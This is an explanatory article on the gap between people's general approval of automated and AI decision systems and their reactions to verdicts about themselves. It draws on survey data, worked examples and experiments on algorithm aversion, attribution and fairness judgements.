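# Approving AI Decision Systems in General and Rejecting Their Verdicts in Person

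## What it means to approve a system and reject its verdict

Governments, employers and schools use fixed rules and automated systems to make decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, gets a job interview or pays a fine. People can judge such a system by what it does for everyone or by what it did to them. These judgements often differ, as when someone who approves of a system in general objects to its decision against them.

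Speed cameras are an everyday case. NPR's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* (2026) describes Carlos Acosta, who retired after 27 years in the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and then got two tickets from cameras in school zones near his house. "I'm all for protecting the kids coming and going from school," Acosta said. But both tickets came in the middle of the day, when the pupils were indoors, and Acosta thinks the cameras exist to raise money. He approves of the cameras' aim, but NPR does not report that he approved of the cameras themselves before he was ticketed. That difference matters for deciding whether he has contradicted himself.

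Endorsement is approval of a rule or system as a whole, without reference to one's own result. A verdict is a system's decision about one person, the decision subject. Each of Acosta's tickets is a verdict. Outcome favourability is whether a verdict gives the decision subject what they wanted. Acceptance is a person's response to a verdict, which researchers measure as satisfaction, judged fairness, compliance or not appealing. These measures can give different results for the same verdict. A driver may pay a fine at once but think it unfair, while another may think the fine fair but appeal because appealing is free.

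Research on new technology uses "acceptance" in another sense. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) defines acceptance of AI as receptiveness to using it, or the decision to use it. People can receive a refusal from a benefit office's software without choosing to use it, so figures on this kind of acceptance are weak evidence of how people respond to verdicts.

### Three comparisons

Claims that people approve in general and object in person rest on three different comparisons, which writers often run together.

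The most direct study asks the same person the same question before and after a verdict. If a driver supports traffic cameras in March, gets a ticket in April and opposes cameras in May, the ticket is the likely cause. But a news story about faulty cameras could also have changed the driver's mind, so a careful researcher also follows drivers who got no ticket.

It is easier to compare people with different stakes, such as ticketed and unticketed drivers. But the two groups can differ even if nobody has changed their mind, because people who drive fast get more tickets and may have disliked cameras from the start. Published totals often do not allow even this comparison. In *CAA study finds more drivers are slowing down for speed cameras* (2025), the motoring club CAA South Central Ontario reports a survey of 1,500 Ontario drivers. About 73% supported cameras in places such as school zones,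 and 23% had received a camera ticket. The ticketed drivers could all be among the supporters, or all among the 27% who did not express support.

Groups also differ for reasons that have little to do with stakes. Ontario banned the cameras in November 2025, after its premier, Doug Ford, had spoken against them for months. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025), a poll of 853 adults in the province, found that 60% of those who had voted for Ford's party thought the ban was the right move, while 69% of New Democrat voters and 67% of Liberal voters thought it was the wrong one. Party loyalty is a more likely reason for that split than differences in who had been fined. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random.

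The remaining comparison is between one person's answers to different questions. Someone may answer yes to "is it right for cars to hold their drivers to the speed limit?" and no to "would you buy a car that did?" The first answer is a moral judgement and the second is a prediction about what the person would buy. They are compatible, because a driver can think that every car should have a limiter and still not want to own the only car that has one. Smaller changes in wording also affect people's answers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose among AI advisers for various tasks and could choose to have none. The proportion who chose none was 26.0% higher when the AI would carry out the action than when it would only give advice on the same task, and 15.0% higher when it would write a draft. The participants had received no verdict between answers.

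The 24-point gap between two Ontario surveys doesn't measure a change of mind, though it is easy to read as a collapse in approval. In March 2025, 73% of drivers surveyed by CAA South Central Ontario supported cameras in school zones and similar places. By December, 49% of adults surveyed by the Angus Reid Institute called the province-wide ban a mistake. The surveys asked different people different questions, and the political situation had changed.

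### A benefit office in numbers

An invented example shows how general approval and personal loss can fit together. A benefit office has 1,000 eligible applicants. Its clerks pay all of them correctly, but slowly. An automated system would pay 950 of them three weeks sooner, which is worth 30 to each. It would wrongly refuse the other 50, and each of those would lose 400. Compared with the clerks, the total effect is:

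(950 × 30) − (50 × 400) = 28,500 − 20,000 = 8,500

That is a gain of 8.5 per applicant. Beforehand, no applicant knows who the 50 will be, and each faces a 95% chance of gaining 30 and a 5% chance of losing 400, which also averages to a gain of 8.5. All 1,000 applicants can therefore approve of the system out of self-interest alone. Afterwards, each of the 50 is 400 worse off than under the clerks, even though nobody reasoned badly.

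The approval depends on the numbers and on what the money means to the applicant. With 70 wrongful refusals instead of 50, the total becomes a loss of 100. The expected benefit of faster payment is 28.5 (95% of 30), and a 5% chance of refusal cancels it if being refused is as bad for the applicant as losing 570. An applicant with no savings and rent due on Friday could easily be in that position, and would have good reason to reject the system from the start.

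People may also face different odds. Suppose one applicant's unusual documents give her a one in five chance of being wrongly refused. Her expected result is (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 400), a loss of 56. If she opposes the system while her neighbours support it, a survey will show a difference between people with different stakes, but no one has been inconsistent.

### What a refused applicant may be objecting to

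Now suppose that all 1,000 applicants did approve of the system, and that one of the 50 receives her refusal. She might say, "I dislike this," and still endorse the system. When she approved of it, she accepted a 5% chance of this result, but she didn't commit herself to being happy about it. A researcher who measured acceptance as satisfaction would therefore record a low score for someone who still thinks the office should keep the system.

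She might say instead, "This is a mistake," meaning that the system has misapplied the rule she approved, which is to pay eligible applicants. In the example, she and the other 49 are right. Accepting a risk of error is different from agreeing that nobody should correct an error once it is found, so she can still complain if an official replies that she agreed to the errors by approving a system that errs in one case out of twenty. A patient who consents to an operation with known complications can still ask for treatment when one occurs.

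Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a verdict about them and have it reconsidered. If appeals cut the loss from each wrongful refusal from 400 to 100, the total gain rises from 8,500 to 23,500, before subtracting the cost of hearing the appeals. Everyone who approved of the system beforehand had reason to want appeals included, and an applicant who appeals is using the system she approved.

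Or she might say, "The rule should not apply to me." She wants the office to exempt her but keep using the system for everyone else, although the only difference between her and the others is that she lost. This demand does conflict with her earlier approval, which covered all applicants, including her.

Some objections look like demands for exemption but are proposals to change the rule. A refused applicant might argue that a clerk should handle every applicant who has no fixed address, herself included. She would have to support that rule for strangers too, even when it slowed down her own payment. Acosta's complaint has the same form, because if midday tickets in school zones are wrong, they are wrong for every driver who gets one. One can disagree with him about midday traffic without accusing him of wanting special treatment. A refused applicant might also learn that appeals take a year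 and come to oppose the system for everybody. She has then changed her mind, perhaps for a good reason, and no longer holds the two views that would conflict.

Counting objections does not distinguish these cases. Any of them may lead to a low satisfaction score, and a person who appeals may be pointing out an error or seeking an exemption. Studies that treat every objection as going back on an earlier approval will therefore overstate how inconsistent people are. The cause of the objections, such as self-interest or new information, is a separate question.

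### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known research on how people respond to automated judgement began with the narrower problem that people often prefer human forecasts, even though statistical models usually forecast better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies to find out when this happens. In three of them, participants played a business-school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done. Most participants first saw feedback on 15 forecasts made by a statistical model, a person or both, while a control group saw none. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus.

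The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. Even so, participants who had watched it perform, and so had seen it make some errors, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Among participants who had watched both the model and the human, 83% had seen the model do better, yet the group still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

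The term algorithm aversion has since come to cover any tendency to reject an algorithm's advice or decision where people would accept the same from a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that later writers often cite the 2015 work as proof of a general distrust, which it did not claim. Participants there who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Logg and her co-authors measured how far people move towards advice:

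weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after advice from people. The effect shrank when participants chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

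Later reviews have found both a preference for AI and an aversion to it. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies and found that people modestly preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). When either condition was missing, people preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average aversion among consumers of d = −0.21, which was close to zero in the most recent years.

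These results compare an algorithm with a human, whereas the gap between endorsement and acceptance is the difference between a person's general view and their response to their own case. Algorithm aversion and this gap can each occur without the other. The refused applicant shows the gap but no algorithm aversion if she would have been just as angry with a clerk. Someone who distrusts algorithms both before and after a verdict shows aversion but no gap.

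Much of this research also studies people in a different position from hers. Dietvorst's participants played the admissions officer rather than the applicant, and Logg's were free to ignore the advice. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) contrasts using an AI tool to predict the price of one's own stocks with applying for a job where an AI system screens the applications. Only the job applicant is a decision subject. Langer and Landers (2021), in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, observe that research first concentrated on decision-makers and only later turned to the people whom decisions target (second parties) and to onlookers (third parties). Yalcin and colleagues, in *Thumbs Up or Down*, found little earlier work comparing how consumers react to favourable and unfavourable decisions about themselves. Researchers still run experiments on delegation. *Beyond algorithm aversion*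 (2025), for example, examines when people hand a financial or romantic decision to an algorithm and when they hand it to a human. They make this choice before any verdict, so it is closer to endorsement than to acceptance.

Much preference data similarly comes from people who will not bear the outcomes they judge. This data consists of the human choices, ratings or votes that developers use to train an AI system or set its rules. Typically, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one, and developers may use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores the system's outputs.

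## Explanations of the gap and what each predicts

Psychologists have several explanations of why people might judge a system differently once it has decided about them, and most predate research on automated verdicts. Nearly all of them predict that people who lose will complain, so complaints alone cannot show which explanation is right. More useful evidence includes how winners react, what strangers think of the same case, and whether the objection existed before the verdict.

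### Self-interest

The simplest explanation is that people support what benefits them. That is enough to explain why applicants in the benefit office approved of a gamble and those who lost it objected.

Sometimes a rule imposes a cost on everyone it covers, and luck has little to do with it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in the review *Social Dilemmas* (1980), defined a social dilemma by two conditions. Each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. For example, a tax office plans automated audits of 100 firms. An audit costs the firm 10 in staff time. By deterring fraud, each audit is also worth 0.3 to every one of the 100 firms. The result for a single firm is:

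- every firm audited: (100 × 0.3) − 10 = 20
- every firm audited except this one: 99 × 0.3 = 29.7
- no firm audited: 0

A firm would most like the office to audit all the others, but it prefers audits for everyone to no audits at all. It can therefore vote sincerely for universal audits and then ask for an exemption. These preferences are consistent, although the firm is still asking for special treatment under a rule it wanted for everyone. In the best-known case involving machines, many people would like others to buy self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passenger to save more pedestrians.

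If self-interest explains the gap, objections should grow with the size of the loss, and full compensation should end them. People who know they are likely to lose should object before any verdict arrives. If drivers who got their fines back the same day opposed the cameras as strongly as drivers who had to pay, that would count against the explanation. Researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as self-interest, because if it can also include pride or peace of mind, no result could prove the explanation wrong.

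### Principle at a distance, detail close up

According to construal level theory, people think about distant things in terms of their purpose and about near things in terms of practical detail. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) sets out the theory for distance in time, and *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) extends it to other people and hypothetical cases. On this view, someone asked about automated benefit decisions in general thinks of prompt payment and equal treatment. When her own form is due on Friday, she thinks about scanning her lease and the helpline that closes at four. Her own verdict is nearer than the general question because it is real, it is happening now and it concerns her.

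In one of the original 1998 experiments, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. "Locking a door" could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. The difference was large (d = 0.92), though with so few people the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66. In another of the 1998 studies, participants planned 81.5 hours of activities for a week a year away and 67.5 hours for the coming week.

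Trope and Liberman also describe an experiment on feedback, which is closer to the subject of verdicts. People preferred accurate but unflattering feedback for the distant future, and flattering but uninformative feedback for the near future. Someone with those preferences would endorse a strict examiner for next year's exam but want a kind one today. Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues similarly found in *When values matter* that people's values predicted their intentions better for distant situations than for near ones.

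Larger studies have since cast doubt on the theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. In a repeat of the experiment with the 19 activities, 2,941 participants chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions if they imagined next year and 9.09 if they imagined tomorrow. This difference (d = 0.08) is 9% of the original one. The results for the other kinds of distance were no better. Whether an event had a 95% or a 5% chance of happening made almost no difference (d = 0.03). Participants described the actions of people unlike themselves less abstractly than those of people like themselves, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but that effect vanished once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer. *Empirical Audit of Construal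 Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies with 6,513 people in total, and 19 failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the 78-laboratory project included many inattentive participants, used faulty translations and manipulated distance weakly or confusingly. They also report a new replication in which distance in time had an effect. Inattention can't be the whole answer, because the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and her colleagues dropped everyone who failed a comprehension check. A better defence is that the project tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly, not whether it changes what they choose, so the results on planned hours and feedback may still be right. But if distance barely affects abstraction, abstraction probably doesn't explain those results,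 and for now the theory is a weak explanation for the gap.

The closeness explanation makes the unusual prediction that winners as well as losers should start giving more weight to practical details, because a favourable verdict is as close to a person as an unfavourable one. If only losers change their views, closeness is not the cause. Approval can even rise as a decision comes nearer, if people dislike the principle but like the details. For example, a driver might dislike the idea of selling road space to people who can pay, and still be glad of the toll lane on the way to the airport.

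### Misjudging how a loss will feel

People may also approve of a risky system because they do not foresee how much they will mind losing. In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (1995), Loewenstein and Adler found that people who did not yet own a mug underestimated the price they would demand for it once it was theirs. An applicant who has started to count on a payment may likewise value it more than they had predicted.

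The best-known research on forecasting feelings, however, suggests the opposite. In the six studies of *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues found that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as an election defeat or rejection by a prospective employer. If applicants make that mistake about a benefit refusal, they will be too reluctant to endorse the system and will find a refusal easier to live with than they feared. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might underestimate how bad she will feel in the first week and overestimate how bad she will feel over the following year. Her objection would then be strongest just after the refusal and would fade even if the office changed nothing.

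Researchers can test this explanation by asking people to forecast their reaction to a refusal and comparing the forecast with the reaction they later report. The explanation fails if people who endorsed the system and then objected had forecast their feelings correctly, or had expected to feel worse than they did. If it is right, people who have been refused before should also forecast more accurately and show a smaller gap.

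### Blaming the judge

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to take credit for success and to blame failure on other people or circumstances. Fritz Heider described it in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). An exam candidate thinks she earned a pass but blames a fail on bad marking, which lets her keep her good opinion of herself.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether pride is the reason. Miller and Ross reviewed the early evidence in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975). They found some support for the claim that people take credit for success, but very little for the claim that they shift blame for failure. They also pointed out that people generally expect to succeed, which could produce the pattern without any wish to protect themselves. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues later combined 266 studies in *Is There a Universal Positivity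 Bias in Attributions?* (2004) and found a large average difference between how people explain good and bad events (d = 0.96), though the size of the difference doesn't establish its cause.

A calculation shows how far expectation alone can go. Take an applicant who is 95% sure that she qualifies for a benefit. The system refuses 5% of qualified applicants and all unqualified ones. If it refuses her, the chance that it has made a mistake is, from her point of view:

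(0.95 × 0.05) ÷ [(0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 1)] = 0.0475 ÷ 0.0975 ≈ 0.49

Before the verdict, she would have put the chance of a wrongful refusal at just under 5%, and now that chance is about even. She may have been too confident that she qualified, but given that confidence, she is right to be suspicious of the verdict.

A researcher could test whether a refused applicant is also protecting her pride by showing her a stranger's refusal based on the same evidence. If she blames the system more for her own refusal than for the stranger's, expectation cannot explain the difference. School lotteries offer another test, because losing a random draw does not reflect a child's ability or a parent's judgement and so should produce little blame from wounded pride. If families who lose a draw condemn the system as harshly as families whose child failed an entrance test, wounded pride is probably not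 the reason. Yalcin and colleagues have tested the role of attribution with algorithmic verdicts.

### Believing that one's own case is unusual

People might think that a system works well for the average person but that they are not average. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed this as the reason patients resist care from AI. They called the worry "uniqueness neglect", the concern that a machine is less able than a doctor to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

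In one of their experiments, participants chose repeatedly among three healthcare providers. The providers could be human or robotic, were 81%, 84% or 87% accurate, and cost $20, $40 or $60. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight participants gave each feature. The average weight was −29.78 for a robotic provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost, so the type of provider mattered slightly more than accuracy within the range tested.

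Other experiments in the series tested the reason for this resistance. It was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and it disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the care was for somebody else. The last result is the closest to the gap between endorsement and acceptance, because participants resisted AI care for themselves but not for other people. But none of them had yet received a diagnosis, so they were not reacting to a verdict.

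Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that the same data also showed people choosing AI when it was the better option. In the skin cancer screening experiment, participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. The average was 4.64 when the AI was slightly more accurate than the human and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people count AI as a disadvantage and weigh it against accuracy and price, not that people always refuse it. A patient can therefore dislike being treated by an AI and still endorse it on balance.

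Later evidence on uniqueness is mixed. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, an experiment weighted to represent the US population, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the AI clinic were 1.27 times as high when its description said that staff would listen carefully to the patient's lifestyle, values and goals. This fits the explanation, but the description also promised a 45-minute interview, which might attract patients who don't see themselves as unique. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, a survey of two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that feeling neglected by human physicians affected people's choices, but found no such effect for worry about neglect by AI.

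The belief can also be correct, as it was for the benefit applicant with unusual documents, but that doesn't show that it explains her objection. If it does explain it, she should be uneasy before the verdict arrives. People who think their own case is typical should also object less than she does, and the explanation fails if they object just as much.

### Learning something from the verdict

These explanations may be unnecessary if people simply learn something new from the verdict. People asked in a survey whether they support automated benefit decisions probably aren't told that the refusal letter gives no reasons, or that the software can't read a handwritten lease. A refused applicant finds out both, and if she then withdraws her approval, she is responding reasonably to evidence.

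This explanation has no founding experiment, but Trope and Liberman give it some indirect support. They note that people usually learn the practical details of an event only as it approaches, and argue that this creates a habit of thinking abstractly about distant events that persists even when the details are available from the start. Researchers can therefore separate the two explanations by giving people the same information at both times. If their views still shift, missing information was not the cause.

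The applicant also learns from the verdict that she has lost. That fact is about her own position and gives her neighbour little reason to change his mind, but a fact about the system, such as a year-long wait for appeals, should worry him too. A researcher could test whether such facts explain her loss of approval by telling people with nothing at stake everything she has learned about the system. If their approval falls as far as hers, the facts are a sufficient explanation. If only hers falls, something else contributes, such as self-interest or blame.

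People can also give too much weight to a real fact. An applicant who already knew that the system wrongly refuses one person in twenty learns very little about its error rate from one wrongful refusal. Dietvorst's participants made a similar mistake when they rejected the better forecaster after seeing it make real errors.

### Machines and human decision-makers

Most of these explanations apply equally to a clerk's decisions. A clerk's refusal harms the applicant as much as a computer's, it can upset her more than she expected, and she can blame the clerk for it. The explanation that people believe their own case is unusual is partly specific to machines, since Longoni and colleagues argue that people expect a machine in particular to overlook what is unusual. The European survey suggests that some patients suspect doctors of overlooking it too.

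Another explanation is specific to machines. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 participants and found that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms are hard to understand and partly because people overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions. If so, people who try and fail to explain how a doctor reaches a diagnosis should then have a weaker preference for the doctor.

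Researchers could test whether the gap depends on the decision-maker being a machine. They would first measure how far people endorse decisions by clerks and by software. They would then give everyone the same refusal, telling a random half that it came from software and the rest that it came from a clerk. If approval falls equally in both groups, the gap has nothing to do with machines. Without the first measurement, the experiment would test only for algorithm aversion.

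The table sets out a prediction for each explanation and a result that would count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Peculiar to machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Objections grow with the loss and end with full compensation | People object as much when they lose nothing | No |
| Construal level | Winners and losers both give more weight to practical detail | Only losers change their views | No |
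| Misjudged feelings | A refusal feels worse than people forecast | It feels as bad as they forecast, or less bad | No |
| Self-serving attribution | People blame the system more for their own refusal than for a stranger's identical one | They blame it equally for both | No |
| Own case unusual | People who think their case is unusual object more, even before a verdict | People who think their case is typical object as much | Partly |
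| New facts | People with nothing at stake change their views when they learn the same facts | Only those who lost change their views | No |
| Overestimated understanding of humans | Trying to explain a human's decision weakens the preference for humans | The preference stays the same | Yes |

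## Experiments that give people a favourable or unfavourable verdict

The simplest way to find out how an unfavourable verdict affects people's opinion of a system is to assign favourable and unfavourable verdicts at random. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in how they rate the system probably comes from the verdict.

An experiment in which an algorithm makes every decision can show that people dislike unfavourable verdicts. To show that people dislike them more when they come from a machine, researchers also need participants who receive unfavourable verdicts from a human. The experiments have produced different results on these two points, although writers often treat evidence of general resentment as evidence of resentment against machines.

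### Passing and failing at random

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Some workers hold a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to better-paid tasks. The researchers told participants that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding the qualification. Each participant read a description of the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates for different groups. In one version, the rates were all about 6%. In the other, the algorithm made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and for 0.7% of white workers and 6.4% of Asian workers.

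Participants then predicted whether they would pass and entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their record. In fact, the researchers had no algorithm and assigned the results at random, which they revealed only at the end. Of the 579 people in the analysis, 292 passed and 287 failed.

On a seven-point scale, participants who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Those who saw the unequal error rates rated it 0.40 points lower than those who saw equal ones (0.18 to 0.62). Among workers who had expected to pass, these estimates imply an average rating of about 4.5 from those who passed under the biased algorithm and about 3.9 from those who failed under the even-handed one.

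The researchers chose how much bias to show, so the findings don't establish that people always care more about their own result than about discrimination. A table showing errors for half of all women might have lowered the ratings more than failing did. The fairness score was also an average of six answers, including whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions. A worker who thought she deserved to pass could therefore give the process a lower fairness score because she thought it was inaccurate.

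As the benefit office example showed, someone who is confident that she qualifies has good reason to doubt a system that refuses her. Such doubt may explain the ratings of the 426 participants who had expected to pass, but it is a weaker explanation for the 153 who had expected to fail. If they thought their record was too poor, a pass would have given them more reason than a fail to doubt the algorithm. Yet they too rated it as fairer when it passed them. Self-interest explains this more easily, although some of them may have expected to fail because they distrusted the algorithm, and a pass could have reassured them.

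*When AI is fairer than humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,880 Americans that also found an effect of self-interest. An AI or a person made a decision about money that helped, harmed or did not affect the participant. Participants judged a decision-maker who was unfair in their favour to be fairer and more moral than one who was unfair in somebody else's favour. In the third experiment, they also rated an unfair decision-maker who benefited them above a fair one who cost them money.

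Neither finding shows that people withdrew an earlier approval. Wang and colleagues asked participants beforehand whether they expected to pass, but not whether they thought the algorithm was fair. The gap between the groups would have been the same if passing had led people to rate the algorithm a point fairer and failing had changed nothing. Some of those who failed may also have disliked the algorithm from the moment they read about it. Most experiments of this type have the same limitation, because participants give their opinion only after the verdict.

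### Successful applicants prefer a human decision-maker

Wang and colleagues had no group that was rejected by a human. The closest they came was telling some participants that staff would consider each of the algorithm's decisions case by case, which made no significant difference to the ratings. Yalcin and colleagues directly compared decisions made by an algorithm with those made by a person. They first asked managers what to expect, and most predicted that customers would react worse to rejection by an algorithm than by a person, but would not care which one accepted them.

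*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers' own summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the usual design. Participants learned that an algorithm or a person had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and then rated the company. Successful applicants thought better of the company, and were more willing to recommend it, when a person had made the decision. Rejected applicants rated the company about the same whether a person or an algorithm had decided. An early abstract reports eleven studies, while Rotterdam School of Management (2022) reports ten.

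Yalcin and colleagues explain this by self-serving attribution, and argue that people find it easier to take credit for success when the judge is human. An applicant can believe that a loan officer saw something special in her, but she thinks of an algorithm as reducing her to numbers. If she is rejected, she can easily blame either one, accusing the human of bias or the algorithm of ignoring what makes her different.

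In some of the studies, the researchers varied how human the decision-maker seemed. Knowledge at Wharton describes one in which participants applied to a country club and all of them got in. They thought better of the club when a person called Sam had admitted them than when a plain algorithm had. They thought about as well of it when the algorithm had a cartoon face and the name Sam as when the person had admitted them. In another study, telling participants that a human was overseeing the algorithm did little to improve their opinions of the company. When participants weren't told who had decided, they reacted as if a person had.

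The attribution account can explain all of this, since a name and a face might help applicants feel that someone has recognised their merits. But people may simply enjoy dealing with something friendly. In *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, Choi and Chao (2021) found that people responded less positively to favourable decisions from AI, and similarly explained this by the fact that participants saw AI as less sociable.

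A lottery could also distinguish between these explanations. If the winners still preferred that a person draw the names, attribution could not be the reason.

### People who lose judge AI to be fairer

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reported six experiments with 2,794 participants in total, and found a difference among losers too. In one experiment, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Winners got the credit and an offer to return to the company, and losers got neither. In another experiment, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus.

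Participants rated the decision-maker's fairness on a seven-point scale. The table gives the differences in points.

| Comparison | Interns' dispute | Bonus dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI minus manager, among winners | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.31 (not significant) |
| AI minus manager, among losers | +0.72 | +0.53 |
| Losers minus winners, manager decided | −1.84 | −2.35 |
| Losers minus winners, AI decided | −0.89 | −1.51 |

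Losing therefore lowered judged fairness whoever decided, but when AI decided, the drop was about half as large in the interns' dispute and about a third smaller for the bonus. In both experiments, losing had a larger effect than who decided.

Choi and Chao argue that people who receive a favourable verdict have little reason to examine the decision-maker, while those who receive an unfavourable one look closely for signs of bias. A manager might have a favourite or hold a grudge, but people tend to assume that software has no such feelings.

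The size of the loss may matter as well. In two experiments, with 248 and 638 participants, people imagined that they had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. Either AI or a manager then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. Participants saw AI as fairer than the manager, and through that found its decision more acceptable, only when the decision was dismissal. The link between fairness and acceptance is a correlation, however, because the researchers assigned the decision-maker at random but could not assign how fair each participant would think it was.

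Choi and Chao also tested whether AI would keep its advantage if people heard about its faults. They preregistered this experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data. All 1,092 participants imagined losing the bonus, and one group read that an algorithm can learn to copy managers' biases. In a later account for general readers, Chao and Choi (2026) write that this group reacted to a negative decision the same way whether it came from AI or a human.

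The published coefficients compare each group with the average of all three. These imply that participants without the reminder rated AI about 0.29 points above the manager, and those with it rated AI about 0.16 points above. The reminder may have removed nearly half of AI's advantage, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that it removed all of it or none.

### Whether the findings conflict

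Three teams found that a person's own result made less difference to their opinion when a machine had decided. Yalcin and colleagues found that it mattered who had decided when the news was good, and participants were less pleased by good news from an algorithm. Choi and Chao found that it mattered when the news was bad, which seemed less unfair coming from AI. In Miazek and Bocian's research, participants' bias towards decisions that benefited them was weaker when AI decided. Those participants also liked the AI less and were less inclined to think it had a mind.

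The two teams may not disagree about winners. Winners in both of Choi and Chao's disputes rated AI slightly lower than the manager, the direction Yalcin and colleagues would predict. In the bonus dispute, the 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from −0.70 to 0.09, so the result is compatible with a moderate preference for the human. The earlier conference abstract by Choi and Chao reports such a preference.

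The studies disagree about people who received unfavourable verdicts, possibly because they measured different things. Yalcin's participants rated a company, and Choi and Chao's rated the fairness of the decision-maker. A rejected applicant might think the bank's software was impartial and still dislike the bank.

Choi and Chao suggest another reason. Loan and membership applicants hope to gain something, whereas employees in a dispute could lose standing or pay they already have. On this view, people hoping for a gain care who gives them good news, and people facing a loss care who gives them bad news. This explanation fits the dismissals well but the bonus less well, because an employee who has not yet received a bonus is also hoping for a gain. An experiment could test both ideas by asking rejected applicants and dismissed employees to rate the organisation and the decision-maker's fairness.

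Neither team found that people mind an unfavourable verdict more when it comes from a machine. Managers had predicted that they would, but Yalcin's applicants did not, and Choi and Chao's employees minded it less.

### Verdicts that participants really received

In five of Choi and Chao's six experiments, the participants only imagined the verdict. Their responses may poorly predict how people react when they lose real money or a real job, especially as people often misjudge how a loss will feel.

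The remaining experiment used a real but small loss. The researchers asked 218 students to click on dots as they appeared on a screen, and said that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. The researchers told every student, regardless of score, that the result was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds. The students again judged AI to be fairer, and those who thought the assessor fair tended to do better in the final round. The AI's perceived lack of emotion helped to explain its advantage statistically, but its perceived objectivity did not. Because nobody passed the practice round, the experiment could compare AI with a human only among people who received an unfavourable verdict.

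*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in 39 courses at a German university, where students needed topics for presentations or projects. The same matching program allocated the topics in every course, but in some courses, chosen at random, the lecturer said that an AI would decide. In the others, the lecturer claimed to be deciding and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable.

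The 329 students gave almost identical ratings whether they believed an AI or the lecturer had decided. Average fairness on a five-point scale was between 3.66 and 3.78 in the AI groups and between 3.77 and 3.79 in the lecturer groups. The data were about five times as likely if the decision-maker made no difference as if it did (a Bayes factor of 0.19). They were about eleven times as likely if an unwelcome topic had the same effect with an AI as with the lecturer than if the effect differed (0.09). Trust, satisfaction and outrage showed no effect of the decision-maker either.

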